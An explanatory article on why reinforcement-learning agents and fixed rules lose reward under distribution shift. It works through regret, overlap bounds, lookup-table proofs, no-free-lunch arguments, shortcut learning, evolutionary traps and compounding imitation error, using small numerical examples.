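# Why agents lose reward when their environment drifts away from training, and how similarity measures describe the loss

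## Agents, environments and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a decision-making system was trained or designed for and those in which it is later used. A robot that learned to walk in a simulator may step onto a wetter floor than the simulator produced, or a driving program built for one city may be used in another. The system then often earns far less reward, and sometimes almost none. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark result for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A trained controller scored 5,751 under its usual conditions and 901 with random noise in its sensor readings, although the robot's body, the track and the scoring stayed the same.

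The terms for describing such losses come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how systems learn from rewards to act well. They also apply to systems that never learn, such as a thermostat or a hand-written trading rule, because these also map observations to actions.

### The agent, its environment and its return

An agent is a system that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action a and gets a reward r, a number that scores the step. The action also moves the environment from its current state s to a next state s′.

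The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s, a), and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small MDPs. The agent occupies one cell of a grid of at most ten by ten, moves left, right, up or down, loses 1 point per step and, in several of the worlds, gains 50 on entering a goal cell.

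Many agents observe only part of the state. For example, a camera view of a door could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different move (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). A partially observable MDP models such cases by adding a rule that maps states to observations.

A policy, written π, is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action. The return of a run is its total reward, usually with later rewards discounted:

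G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy interprets discounting as assuming that the run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. With γ = 0.99, the expected run length is therefore about 100 steps. Since the policy and the environment may both involve chance, the quantity of interest is the expected return J(π; M), the average return of policy π over many runs in environment M.

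The regret of a policy π in environment M is J(π*; M) − J(π; M), the difference between the return of the best policy, π*, and the return of π. While the environment stays fixed, the first term is constant, so lowering regret is the same as raising return. *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this equivalence to justify training on regret. The equivalence no longer holds when the environment changes, because the best achievable return changes too.

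### A distribution over environments

An agent rarely faces only one environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2023) uses a contextual MDP to describe a family of environments. A parameter called the context determines the starting states, dynamics, observations and rewards, and stays fixed during a run. In Procgen, a suite of video games for testing agents, the context is the random seed used to generate a level. In medicine, it could be the patient, because people react differently to the same treatment and produce different measurements.

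A distribution D over environments says how often each member of the family turns up. The expected return of a policy under D is

J(π; D) = E[J(π; M)], with M drawn at random from D.

J(π; D) is the expected return of a policy π over environments drawn from a distribution D. We can estimate it by running the policy in many environments drawn from D and averaging the returns. The training distribution, D₀, gives the probabilities with which environments occurred when the policy was learned or designed. The deployment distribution, D₁, gives the probabilities with which they occur in use. Distribution shift means that D₀ and D₁ differ. The fall in expected return is J(π; D₀) − J(π; D₁).

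Kirk and colleagues call the corresponding difference between training and test scores the generalisation gap, and they warn against relying on it alone. A policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero because its training return is already near the default level, the return available to a policy that ignores its observations. The gap can also hide a real weakness if the test set happens to be easier than the training set. Reports of the gap should therefore include the return itself.

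### What can shift

A self-driving car, an example from Kirk and colleagues, can face changes in every part of the model. A new city changes the starting states. Dusk or fog changes the observations that a given state produces. A different road surface changes the dynamics, so the same turn of the wheel moves the car differently. A new destination changes the reward rule.

The mix of tasks can also shift while each task stays the same. For example, a clinic's patients may become older on average. The clinic still treats the same kinds of patient, but in different proportions, and a treatment policy that did well on the old mix may do badly on the new one. In the notation above, the environments M stay the same and only their weights in D change.

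Wibowo and colleagues add the implementation of the policy to this list. If engineers round a network's numbers to fit it onto cheaper hardware, the same learned parameters can yield different actions. Wibowo and colleagues count a change as a shift only if it alters some rule that generates the interaction, so different-looking data are not enough. For example, the dynamics shift if obstacles that moved one cell per step start moving two because their rule has changed. Obstacles that keep moving one cell per step under a fixed rule produce new observations without any shift. Likewise, an agent that visits new states because it has learned a better policy has not undergone a shift, though it may well be acting where it has little experience.

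Some shifts don't show up in the observations. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored, so the picture "left" still appears 70% of the time. The starting states and the observation rule have both changed, but someone monitoring only the camera feed would find nothing wrong until the agent moved.

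The size of the loss depends heavily on which part of the environment changes. In the HalfCheetah tests, sensor noise reduced the controller's score by 84%. Noise of the same standard deviation in its motor commands, which amounts to a change in the dynamics, reduced it by 34%. The comparison is rough, since equal standard deviations need not be equally severe disturbances, but it shows that "robust to distribution shift" is an incomplete claim unless the shift is specified. Much of the available testing also covers only the shifts that are easy to create, since repainting or rearranging a simulated scene takes less work than altering its physics. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state and 29 the observations, while 19 vary the dynamics.

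### New cases and new distributions

An agent can meet an unfamiliar environment even when the process that produces environments has not changed. The usual Procgen test trains an agent on 200 levels sampled at random from a generator, then scores it on new levels from the same generator's full range. An agent that fails this test has memorised its training levels, and the natural remedy is to train it on more levels from the generator. Moving a robot from a simulator to a real building does change the process. The simulator could never have produced that building, and a million more simulated runs may contain nothing like it.

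Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured both situations on six simulated control tasks. For HalfCheetah, they drew joint friction from the range 0.5 to 1.1 in a moderate version of the task, and from 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in an extreme version. They varied other physical properties in the same way. Agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, succeeded in 78% of runs when training and testing used a single fixed setting, 71% when both drew from the same moderate range, and 48% when the test settings lay outside those used in training. The order of these rates is more informative than their size, because they chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the fixed setting would struggle in the moderate version and fail in the extreme one.

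Whether a test counts as a new distribution depends on what the agent trained on. In one world from Leike and colleagues, the agent must cross a field of lava by a bridge, and the test map moves the bridge by one cell. This is a shift for an agent trained on a single map, but it would be close to an ordinary case for an agent trained on maps with the bridge in many positions. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on a text version of this world without any training on the task. Three scored between −34 and −55 and the fourth about −7, where the maximum is roughly 40. These scores show how badly the models did in an unfamiliar world, but they don't show a loss of reward caused by the shift, because the models had no earlier score on the original map for comparison.

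Some shifts happen once, at deployment. Others, called drift, grow while the agent works. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, illustrate the difference with three hypothetical agents that all average a return of 10 under a worsening shift. One holds steady. Another begins with the highest return of the three and ends with the lowest, but the average doesn't show this decline. When the environment keeps changing, no single policy is best throughout, so theorists use dynamic regret, which compares the agent at each moment with the best policy for that moment.

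### A machine with two actions

These quantities are easy to compute in a small example. A machine can run in "fast" mode, which earns 1 per step, or "careful" mode, which earns 0.8 per step. Neither mode ever fails in training. In deployment, "careful" still never fails, but "fast" fails with probability δ at each step, after which the machine earns nothing forever. The discount factor is 0.99.

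In training, a policy that always picks "fast" has a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Always picking "careful" gives 0.8 × 100 = 80, so any learning algorithm that works will settle on "fast".

For deployment, let V be the value of a machine that still works and always runs fast. It earns 1 now. With probability 1 − δ it survives to the next step, where its value is V again but discounted by 0.99. So V = 1 + 0.99(1 − δ)V, which gives

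V = 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − δ)).

"Careful" is worth 80 whatever δ is. V equals 80 when δ is about 0.0025, or one failure in 400 steps, and "careful" is the better choice when δ is higher. The machine has only one working state, so the best policy always takes the same action there, and regret is the larger of the two values minus the value of the action in use.

| Failure probability δ | Return of "fast" | Return of "careful" | Fall in return of "fast" | Regret of "fast" |
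|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 80 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 80 | 49.7 | 29.7 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 80 | 90.8 | 70.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 80 | 98.0 | 78.0 |

A failure rate of 1% per step halves the return. Discounting by γ is already equivalent to a 1% chance per step that the run ends. The failures roughly double that chance, so the expected number of steps falls from 100 to about 50. The agent gets no warning, because everything it observes before the first failure matches training, and no action helps afterward.

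This is a shift in the dynamics, but the same numbers can also illustrate a shift in the mix of machines. Suppose some machines are sound (δ = 0), others are fragile (δ = 0.1), and nobody can tell them apart. If 5% were fragile in training and 40% are fragile in deployment, the average return from always running fast falls from 95.5 to 63.7. Both types were present in training, but "careful" is now the better of the two fixed choices, as it is whenever the fragile share exceeds about 22%.

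In the row for δ = 0.001, return falls but regret is zero. "Fast" earns 9 points less than before, but it is still the best action available, so a perfectly informed agent would lose the same 9. If a power cut stops the machine whatever the agent does, return drops from 100 to 0 and regret is still 0, because no policy could do better. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) explains that selecting training levels for low return tends to pick impossible ones, on which even the best policy does poorly, whereas selecting for high regret avoids them.

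Regret can also appear when reward doesn't fall. Suppose the reward rule changed so that "careful" earned 1.5 per step and "fast" still never failed. A machine that kept running fast would collect 100, as it did in training, but it could have earned 150 by running carefully.

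## The argument that reward falls toward zero

The claim that reward falls toward zero when environments change rests on three premises:

1. A designer, a learning algorithm or natural selection chose the policy π only for its return on the training distribution D₀.
2. The deployment distribution D₁ has only a small overlap s with D₀. The overlap is the probability mass that the two distributions share.
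3. On the part of D₁ outside the overlap, π does no better than the default level b, the return of a policy that ignores its observations.

Let Vmax be the highest return that any policy can earn in any of the environments. Then

J(π; D₁) ≤ s·Vmax + (1 − s)·b.

As s approaches 0, the right-hand side approaches b. "Zero" in the claim is shorthand for b.

### Splitting the deployment distribution

Suppose a delivery robot trained in offices half the time and in hospitals the other half. Its owner now uses it in hospitals 20% of the time and in warehouses 80% of the time. The two distributions overlap only in hospitals, by 0.2, so s = 0.2. The robot's expected return is 0.2 times its return in hospitals plus 0.8 times its return in warehouses. If it can earn at most 100 in a hospital and at most 5 in a warehouse, its expected return is at most 24.

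The general derivation follows the same steps. For each environment M, take the smaller of D₀(M) and D₁(M). The overlap is the sum of these values:

s = Σ min(D₀(M), D₁(M)).

Dividing the smaller values by s gives a probability distribution C, the shared part of D₁. Subtracting them from D₁ and dividing what remains by 1 − s gives another distribution, N, the new part. So D₁ is a mixture that draws from C with probability s and from N with probability 1 − s. Expected return is an average, so it splits in the same proportions:

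J(π; D₁) = s·J(π; C) + (1 − s)·J(π; N).

The return on C is at most Vmax by definition, and the return on N is at most b by the third premise. Substituting these two limits gives the inequality. With Vmax = 100 and b = 5:

| Overlap s | Most the shared part can add | Most the new part can add | Upper limit on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.5 | 90.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
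| 0.01 | 1 | 4.95 | 5.95 |

Everything here is arithmetic except the third premise. The first premise doesn't appear in the formula, but is there to make the third believable. Two policies that act alike in every training environment have the same training return, even if one earns 100 elsewhere and the other earns 5, so selection on training return can't favour either one. The lack of selection for good behaviour in new environments doesn't imply, without a further argument, that behaviour there will be no better than default.

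The inequality gives only an upper limit, and the actual return can be much lower. In the earlier example of sound and fragile machines, 5% were fragile in training and 40% are fragile in deployment. The overlap is 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, and the new part consists entirely of fragile machines. Always running carefully earns 80 on these, so b is at least 80 and the upper limit is at least 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 80 = 93. The policy in use, which always runs fast, averages 63.7.

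### What "zero" means

Many policies ignore their observations, and b should be the highest return that any of them gets on the new part, so that the inequality covers them all. How far reward can fall then depends on the task.

In some tasks b is zero. *MultiVerse* (2026) is a benchmark in which language-model agents use software tools to carry out requests. An agent that gave one fixed, uninformative reply and called no tools succeeded on none of the benchmark's 397 validation tasks. In other tasks, an agent can earn reward by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The test checks the final state of a database, and in some tasks the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged. An agent that had lost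 all its skill could therefore still score 38% on the airline tasks.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced Atari 2600 games as a test for learning agents, compares their scores with those of 37 simple baselines. One acts at random, and others repeat a single action for the whole game. In Freeway, the random agent scores close to 0 and learning agents score between 10 and 20, so a fall to the random agent's level would remove nearly all of their score. In Asteroids, none of the learning agents tested beat the random agent, so they had no advantage over it to lose.

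The default level can come close to Vmax. Many Atari games were deterministic in the original test set-up, so a fixed sequence of button presses always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) discusses an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this, and proposes a remedy called "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes, at random, repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Without such randomness, an agent can do well by replaying a memorised sequence and ignoring the screen, and the inequality then hardly limits the return.

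The value of b can be negative when every step carries a penalty. In the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, the agent loses 1 point per step. If no single repeated move reaches the goal, an agent that pushes against a wall for 100 steps scores −100. With b = −100, Vmax = 40 and s = 0.1, the upper limit is 4 − 90 = −86.

A rescaled version of the inequality removes this dependence on the scoring. Provided that Vmax is greater than b,

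(J(π; D₁) − b) / (Vmax − b) ≤ s.

The left-hand side is the policy's gain over the default level, as a fraction of the possible gain. If the three premises hold, this fraction is at most the overlap, so it falls to zero or below as the overlap shrinks to zero.

### A proof for lookup tables

The third premise needs no further argument when the policy is a lookup table, which lists an action for each of a finite number of inputs and gives the same default action for every other input. Winter Cross proved in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* that such a policy can't keep up with a growing environment any better than its default action does.

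The proof uses a sequence of finite environments E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. Each contains all the states and transitions of the one before, plus a layer of new states. There is no reward function. Instead, each environment comes with a finite set of goals, and the goals of smaller environments carry over to larger ones. A starting state together with a goal is called an initial condition. The performance of a policy π in Eₙ is its total probability of success over all the initial conditions c in that environment:

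Pₙ(π) = Σ Pr(success | c, π).

Cross defines robustness as the rate at which Pₙ grows with n. Pₙ grows as fast as the number of initial conditions if the policy always succeeds, and in the worst case it eventually stops growing. Performance in a single environment would be a poor guide to a policy's structure, because a large enough table comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance in any finite environment.

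A policy's input at each step is the history so far together with the goal. The proof has four steps:

1. Every input contains the initial condition of its run. A finite table therefore mentions only finitely many initial conditions, say K of them.
2. Split the sum Pₙ(π) into the conditions that the table mentions and the conditions that it doesn't.
3. In a run from an unmentioned condition, the starting state and goal stay part of the input throughout, so no input in the run is ever in the table. The policy takes its default action d at every step and succeeds exactly as often as the policy π_d, which always takes d.
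4. The K mentioned conditions add at most 1 each. So Pₙ(π) ≤ K + Pₙ(π_d).

K doesn't change as the environment grows, so the table's performance grows no faster than that of its default action. As in the overlap argument, performance splits into a familiar part that adds at most a fixed amount and a new part that stays at the default level.

Suppose a table has the right entries for 1,000 initial conditions, and its default action succeeds in 1% of all others.

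| Initial conditions | Total success | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,090 | 0.109 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,990 | 0.011 |

Average success falls as the number of conditions grows without limit while K stays fixed. Cross's theorem concerns the growth of total success, which never falls. The overlap formula gives the same figures. If training was uniform over the first 1,000 conditions and deployment is uniform over 10,000, then s = 0.1 and the average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. If the default action succeeded 90% of the time, the average would instead level off near 0.9. Cross notes that a default policy may be very robust in some environments, and expects, but does not prove, that complex and structured environments will reward more complex policies.

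The theorem has a corollary about how robust policies must work inside. Cross assumes that a finite-state machine implements the policy. The machine reads the input one character at a time, moves between a finite number of internal states, and outputs the action attached to the state where it stops. If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every default policy, the theorem implies that the policy isn't a lookup table. At least two of its actions must therefore each be the response to infinitely many inputs. Otherwise, one action would cover all but a finite list of inputs, and the policy would be a lookup table.

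A machine with finitely many states can send infinitely many strings to the same action only by going around a loop. The policy's machine must therefore contain at least two "classifying cycles", one for each of the two actions. For example, a machine that outputs one action if the input ends in 0 and the other if it ends in 1 has one state for each case, and each state loops back to itself while the same character repeats. Cross counts cycles by action, so a single loop through two states with different outputs also meets this requirement.

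This is a small amount of structure, since a machine that checks only the last character of its input is far from what most people would call an agent. Cross presents the result as a starting point. Similar results hold if the environments are separate instead of nested, if one environment stays fixed while its list of goals grows, or if the policy runs on a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a simple form of unlimited memory.

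### Filtering out tables

Cross was working on the agent structure problem, the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the internal structure of one. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes this conjecture as still "pre-formal". A lookup table is the obvious counterexample, because a large enough one can copy any agent's behaviour for a limited time.

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, starts with a class of environments, a class of policies and a measure of performance. Running each policy in every environment up to a time t gives it an overall score, and Altair then discards all policies that score below a threshold. Altair hopes to show that the remaining policies must have agent-like structure, meaning a model of the world, a planning process and a representation of what the agent values.

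Tables pass this filter, so Altair suggests two ways to remove them. One is to limit the length of the policy's description. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates the minimum size. For 1,000 inputs with 1,000 different outputs, all of them distinct strings, even the most efficient encoding needs 2,000 × log₂ 2,000 bits, or about 22,000. A shorter program that gets all 1,000 right can't be a table, but it might still compute a wrong function that happens to match the right one on the inputs tested.

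Altair also suggests enlarging the class of environments until the lookup table has no rows for the cases being tested. The fall in reward then serves as a test, because a policy that keeps its score as the class grows must be doing something other than looking up stored cases. Altair doesn't prove that such a policy must have a world model or make plans, and considers a disproof equally interesting. Theorems that link good performance to world models need further conditions.

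Neither suggestion shows that a trained neural network will fail in new environments. A network processes an unfamiliar input with the same parameters that it fitted to familiar ones, rather than using a separate default for inputs missing from a list, and its output may be good or bad.

### Worlds without regularities

The no-free-lunch theorems extend the conclusion from tables to all learners, but they assume a world without regularities. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves one version by counting. Suppose a function assigns one of k answers to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the answers to m of them. Exactly k^(n−m) functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of these, a fraction 1/k, give any particular answer. If all functions are equally likely, every guess about an unseen input is right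 with probability 1/k, however the learner arrived at it. Always giving the same answer does equally well, so the default level is 1/k and no learner can beat it on unseen inputs.

For example, let inputs and answers be the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and suppose a learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with the remainder taken after division by 19, fits all three cases but sends 0 to 9, where most people would guess 0. In all, 19¹⁶ functions fit the three cases, and each possible answer for 0 appears in exactly 19¹⁵ of them.

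Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evolution. In their example, each creature in an unlimited population is hard-wired to compute one of these functions. Each day the creatures all receive the same input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three correctly. But if the first generation was a uniform sample of all the functions, only one survivor in 19 handles a new input correctly on day four, the same fraction as if there had been no selection.

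Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) show in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* how little the choice of learner matters under these assumptions. They consider bowls of oatmeal that differ in three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty. The two untasted kinds can be tasty or not in four combinations. Any pair of predictions is fully right under one combination, half right under two and fully wrong under one. The expected error is therefore 1/2 whether a rule continues past patterns, does the opposite, or always predicts "tasty".

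The usual reply is that real environments aren't uniformly random. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who said that a uniform distribution over all functions describes a universe in which learning is impossible. Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, accepts part of this in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He says he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and doesn't advocate it. In his account, a learner's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it faces, but knowing that the real distribution is non-uniform isn't enough to identify which learner matches it.

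There is also direct evidence that real data have structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections. The labels compressed well, which random labels would almost certainly not do, so a uniformly random origin can be ruled out with very high confidence. The researchers also reshaped tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and fed them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned patterns that held for new rows, although the "images" had no spatial structure. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that very different real problems share a bias toward simplicity, and that neural networks have the same bias.

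This is a good answer to the claim that no learner can beat chance on unseen cases. It is a weaker answer to the argument about falling reward, because the new rows came from the same source as the training rows. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the problem they address from failure on data outside the training distribution.

Experience with many different problems doesn't avoid the counting argument either. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if every sequence of problems is equally likely, solving the first hundred gives a learner no information about the next, so the learner must start with some preference among the possibilities. They favour a preference for functions that short programs can compute, and suggest that evolution may have begun with a similar one, since simple molecular machinery produces simple functions more often than complicated ones.

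Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker version of the theorem that doesn't assume a uniform distribution. Every rule that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another such rule does well, so no learner is safe under every possible shift. The third premise depends on whether a given policy will lose its reward under a given shift, which the theorem doesn't settle.

### Where the third premise fails

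The simplest counterexample uses only training environments. Let D₀ be uniform over ten environments, and let D₁ always produce the first of them. The first environment has probability 0.1 in training and 1 in deployment, so the overlap is 0.1. With Vmax = 100 and b = 5, the argument's upper limit on return is 14.5. But an agent that earns 100 in all ten environments still earns 100 under D₁.

The arithmetic of the split is correct, but calling N "new" is misleading because N and the shared part C both consist of the first environment. The split counts an environment as new if it is more common in deployment than in training, even if the agent has mastered it. The third premise is false here because the agent's return on N is 100, far above the default level.

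Swapping the two distributions leaves the overlap at 0.1, because overlap is symmetric. But an agent that trained only on the first environment and is then tested on all ten equally often faces nine unfamiliar ones. If it earns 100 in the first and 5 in each of the others, its average return is 14.5, exactly at the limit. The same overlap is therefore compatible with both no loss and a loss of 85.5.

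Coverage, which asks whether everything likely in deployment occurred often enough in training, separates these cases. Let c be the probability, under D₁, of environments that occurred in training at all. If the policy does no better than b in the rest, then

J(π; D₁) ≤ c·Vmax + (1 − c)·b.

In the original example c is 1 and the limit rises to 100, while in the reversed example c is 0.1 and the limit stays at 14.5. Full coverage doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps its reward, though. The fragile machines occurred in training, and the policy still lost heavily when they became common.

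The third premise can also fail in environments that never occurred in training. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops. An agent that follows the rule "stay against the left wall" always reaches the end of such a maze, even if neither the agent nor the rule's designer has seen it before. The agent can therefore succeed every time with an overlap of zero. The rule isn't a default policy, since the agent has to sense where the walls are, but it involves no learning or planning. It works because all these mazes share a property the rule depends on.

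A table can also exploit a regularity if the program first does some computation on the input. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* includes the function that squares the last digit of a number. A program that extracts the last digit and looks up its square in a table of ten entries is correct for every whole number. Cross's proof doesn't apply to this program, because the ten entries cover infinitely many inputs.

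Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, tested how much such regularities matter by training networks to predict sin(x). The training values of x ran from −π to π and the test values from π to 3π. One network received x itself. Another, with the same architecture, received sin(x) and cos(x), which repeat every 2π, so its designers had built the periodicity into its inputs. Both networks had an error of 0.3% on the training range. On the test range, the second network's error was still 0.3%, while the first network's was 155.9%.

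Always answering 0 would give an error of 100% by the same measure, so the network without the periodic inputs did worse than a constant answer. The network with them lost no accuracy. This difference did not appear in their results on the training range. The task is prediction, with no actions or rewards, but it isolates the step that the argument about reward depends on.

The training data may not reveal which regularity is the right one. For example, one degree-nine polynomial stays within about 1% of the sine curve between −π and π but moves far away from it outside that range. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, if the data are noisy enough, no test confined to the training range can reliably tell two such candidates apart. Assuming that the true function is smooth doesn't help, because both candidates are smooth. This is why the structure that Goldblum and colleagues found in real data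 can make learning work within a distribution without making it work outside. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) similarly concludes, for a broader class of learning problems, that any guarantee needs an assumption connecting the region a learner has observed with the region where it is evaluated.

A wrong assumption can lead to larger errors than no assumption. Aguilar and colleagues also generated noisy data from x² for x between 1 and 2, then fitted a model that assumed exponential growth. Its error was 3.2% on the training range but more than 9,999% for x between 2 and 10, where an ordinary network that received x directly had an error of 85.1%.

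## How fixed rules and trained policies fail

A fixed rule can fail when its designer's assumptions about the environment stop holding. A trained policy also relies on assumptions, but they come from its training data, and its users may not know what they are.

### Hard-wired rules

The left-wall rule for mazes assumes that all the walls connect. When they do, a robot that keeps its left side to the wall passes through each corridor at most twice, once in each direction. In a maze with 1,000 corridors, it reaches the exit after at most 2,000 passages without needing memory.

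In a maze with loops, some walls are disconnected from the rest. The simplest example is a pillar one cell wide in an open room. A robot that starts beside the pillar walks around it and after eight moves returns to the same cell, facing the same way. Its next move depends only on its heading and the walls beside it, so it circles forever. If it loses a point for each step, it scores no better than an agent that pushes against a wall.

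Following a wall still works in a maze with loops if the entrance and exit are both openings in the outer wall. The rule fails when the robot starts beside a detached wall or when the outer wall doesn't lead past the goal. The Pledge algorithm, a more elaborate fixed rule, solves the first problem. The robot walks in a chosen direction until it meets an obstacle, then follows the obstacle while adding up its turns. It leaves only when it again faces the chosen direction and its turns add up to zero. This gets a robot out of any finite two-dimensional maze, but it doesn't work for finding a goal inside the maze from an entrance in the outer wall.

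Expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, have the same weakness. Suppose a triage program refers patients for an urgent test if their temperature reading is above 38 and their neck is stiff. The rule works for thousands of new patients. Then the hospital buys thermometers that report Fahrenheit. A healthy temperature of 37°C is 98.6°F, so the program now treats everyone as feverish and refers every patient with a stiff neck. A person would see that 98.6 can't be a Celsius reading, but the program has no rule about impossible temperatures because nobody thought to write one.

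Engineers call this brittleness, meaning that a system performs well within its intended domain and fails abruptly just outside it. An expert system can fail when no rule matches the input and it falls back on a default response, as a lookup table does. The triage program fails by applying a rule that matches when it shouldn't, which is harder to notice because the wrong referrals look just like the right ones.

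### Evolutionary traps

Natural selection has given many animals an instinct to respond to a cue, such as a smell or the length of the day, that was a good guide to food or safety for their ancestors. An evolutionary trap arises when the environment changes so that the cue leads them to a harmful choice. *The evolution of personality disorders* gives the examples of insects that lay their eggs on asphalt instead of on a pond, and seabirds that eat floating plastic in preference to fish.

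A fixed timing rule can also become a trap. Suppose a bird species migrates when the days reach a certain length, and for many generations this rule has brought the birds to their breeding ground just as food was most plentiful. Warmer springs then move the food peak 12 days earlier, but the length of the day on a given date doesn't change, so the birds arrive 12 days late. If a well-timed brood produces five surviving chicks and each day of delay reduces that by a quarter of a chick, a brood now produces two. *Cues and the optimal timing of activities under environmental changes* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2011) gives a general model for calculating how much fitness, or reproductive success, an animal loses by failing to time an activity optimally. In reinforcement learning terms, this loss is the regret of the animal's timing rule.

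A trap can also arise in a laboratory. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, bred two-spotted spider mites for ten generations under three regimes that selected for different choices of host plant. The mites preferred cucumber to tomato at the start and still did at the end, even though the preference had become maladaptive and the experimenters had selected on it directly. Ten generations is a short time in evolution, but many human changes to the environment happen just as fast.

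### Shortcuts

A trained policy can fail in a similar way by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicted reward in training but doesn't in deployment. If two features always occur together in training, a policy that relies on the wrong one can earn as much reward as a policy that relies on the right one. A policy that uses a shortcut may also earn more in training than a sound policy because the shortcut takes less effort to use.

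As an example of the second case, suppose a reward of 1 lies on the left in 90% of runs and on the right in 10%. An agent can look at a sign that shows the correct side, but looking reduces its reward by 0.15. An agent that always looks earns 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 per run, while one that always goes left without looking earns 0.9 on average, so training favours the shortcut. If the proportions reverse in deployment, the agent that looks still earns 0.85, but the one that goes left earns only 0.1. Always going right would now earn 0.9, so the shortcut falls far below the default level.

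Galozy (2026) tested this in a small gridworld in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*. An agent could make a detour that revealed which of two goals held the reward. The first goal held the reward with probability 0.9, and Galozy then reversed the odds without retraining the agent. A policy that ignored the information earned a high return before the reversal and far less after it, while the return of a policy that used the information stayed stable.

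Galozy also proves a limit on the reward a policy can get from such a shortcut. Suppose the two situations call for different actions, and each wrong action reduces reward by at least Δ. A policy that ignores the information has the same action probabilities in both situations. Its probabilities of choosing correctly in each situation therefore add up to at most 1, so it is right no more than half the time in at least one of them. If deployment consists entirely of that situation, the policy loses at least Δ/2 on average, however high its return was in training.

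Further training can turn a sound policy into one that relies on a shortcut. In another experiment, Galozy trained agents with memory on an even mix of the two situations, and they learned to use the information. Galozy then continued training with one situation making up 98% of the cases. The agents' return on this new mix remained stable, but their actions depended less and less on the information. This dependence weakened before their performance fell under the reversed mix, so someone who watched only the training return would have missed the change.

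### Compounding error

A policy that makes few mistakes in familiar states can still lose most of its reward, because one mistake may lead to states where it makes many more. The standard analysis concerns behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions in the states the expert visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the possible loss grows with the square of the task's length.

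Let a run last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, averaged over the run. The argument has three steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy does what the expert would have done, so it stays in states that the expert would visit. If its error rate at step t is ε_t in those states, the probability that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t.
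2. After that mistake the policy may be in a state that never appeared in training. At worst, it loses 1 on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps, which is at most T in total.
3. The expected loss is therefore at most T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T). Since the error rates average ε, their sum is Tε, and the loss is at most εT².

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, so a policy that is right 99% of the time may lose all its reward. For example, suppose the policy always makes a mistake at the first step and would make none in the expert's later states. Its average error is 1 in 100, but if that first mistake is impossible to recover from, the policy loses the reward from all 100 steps.

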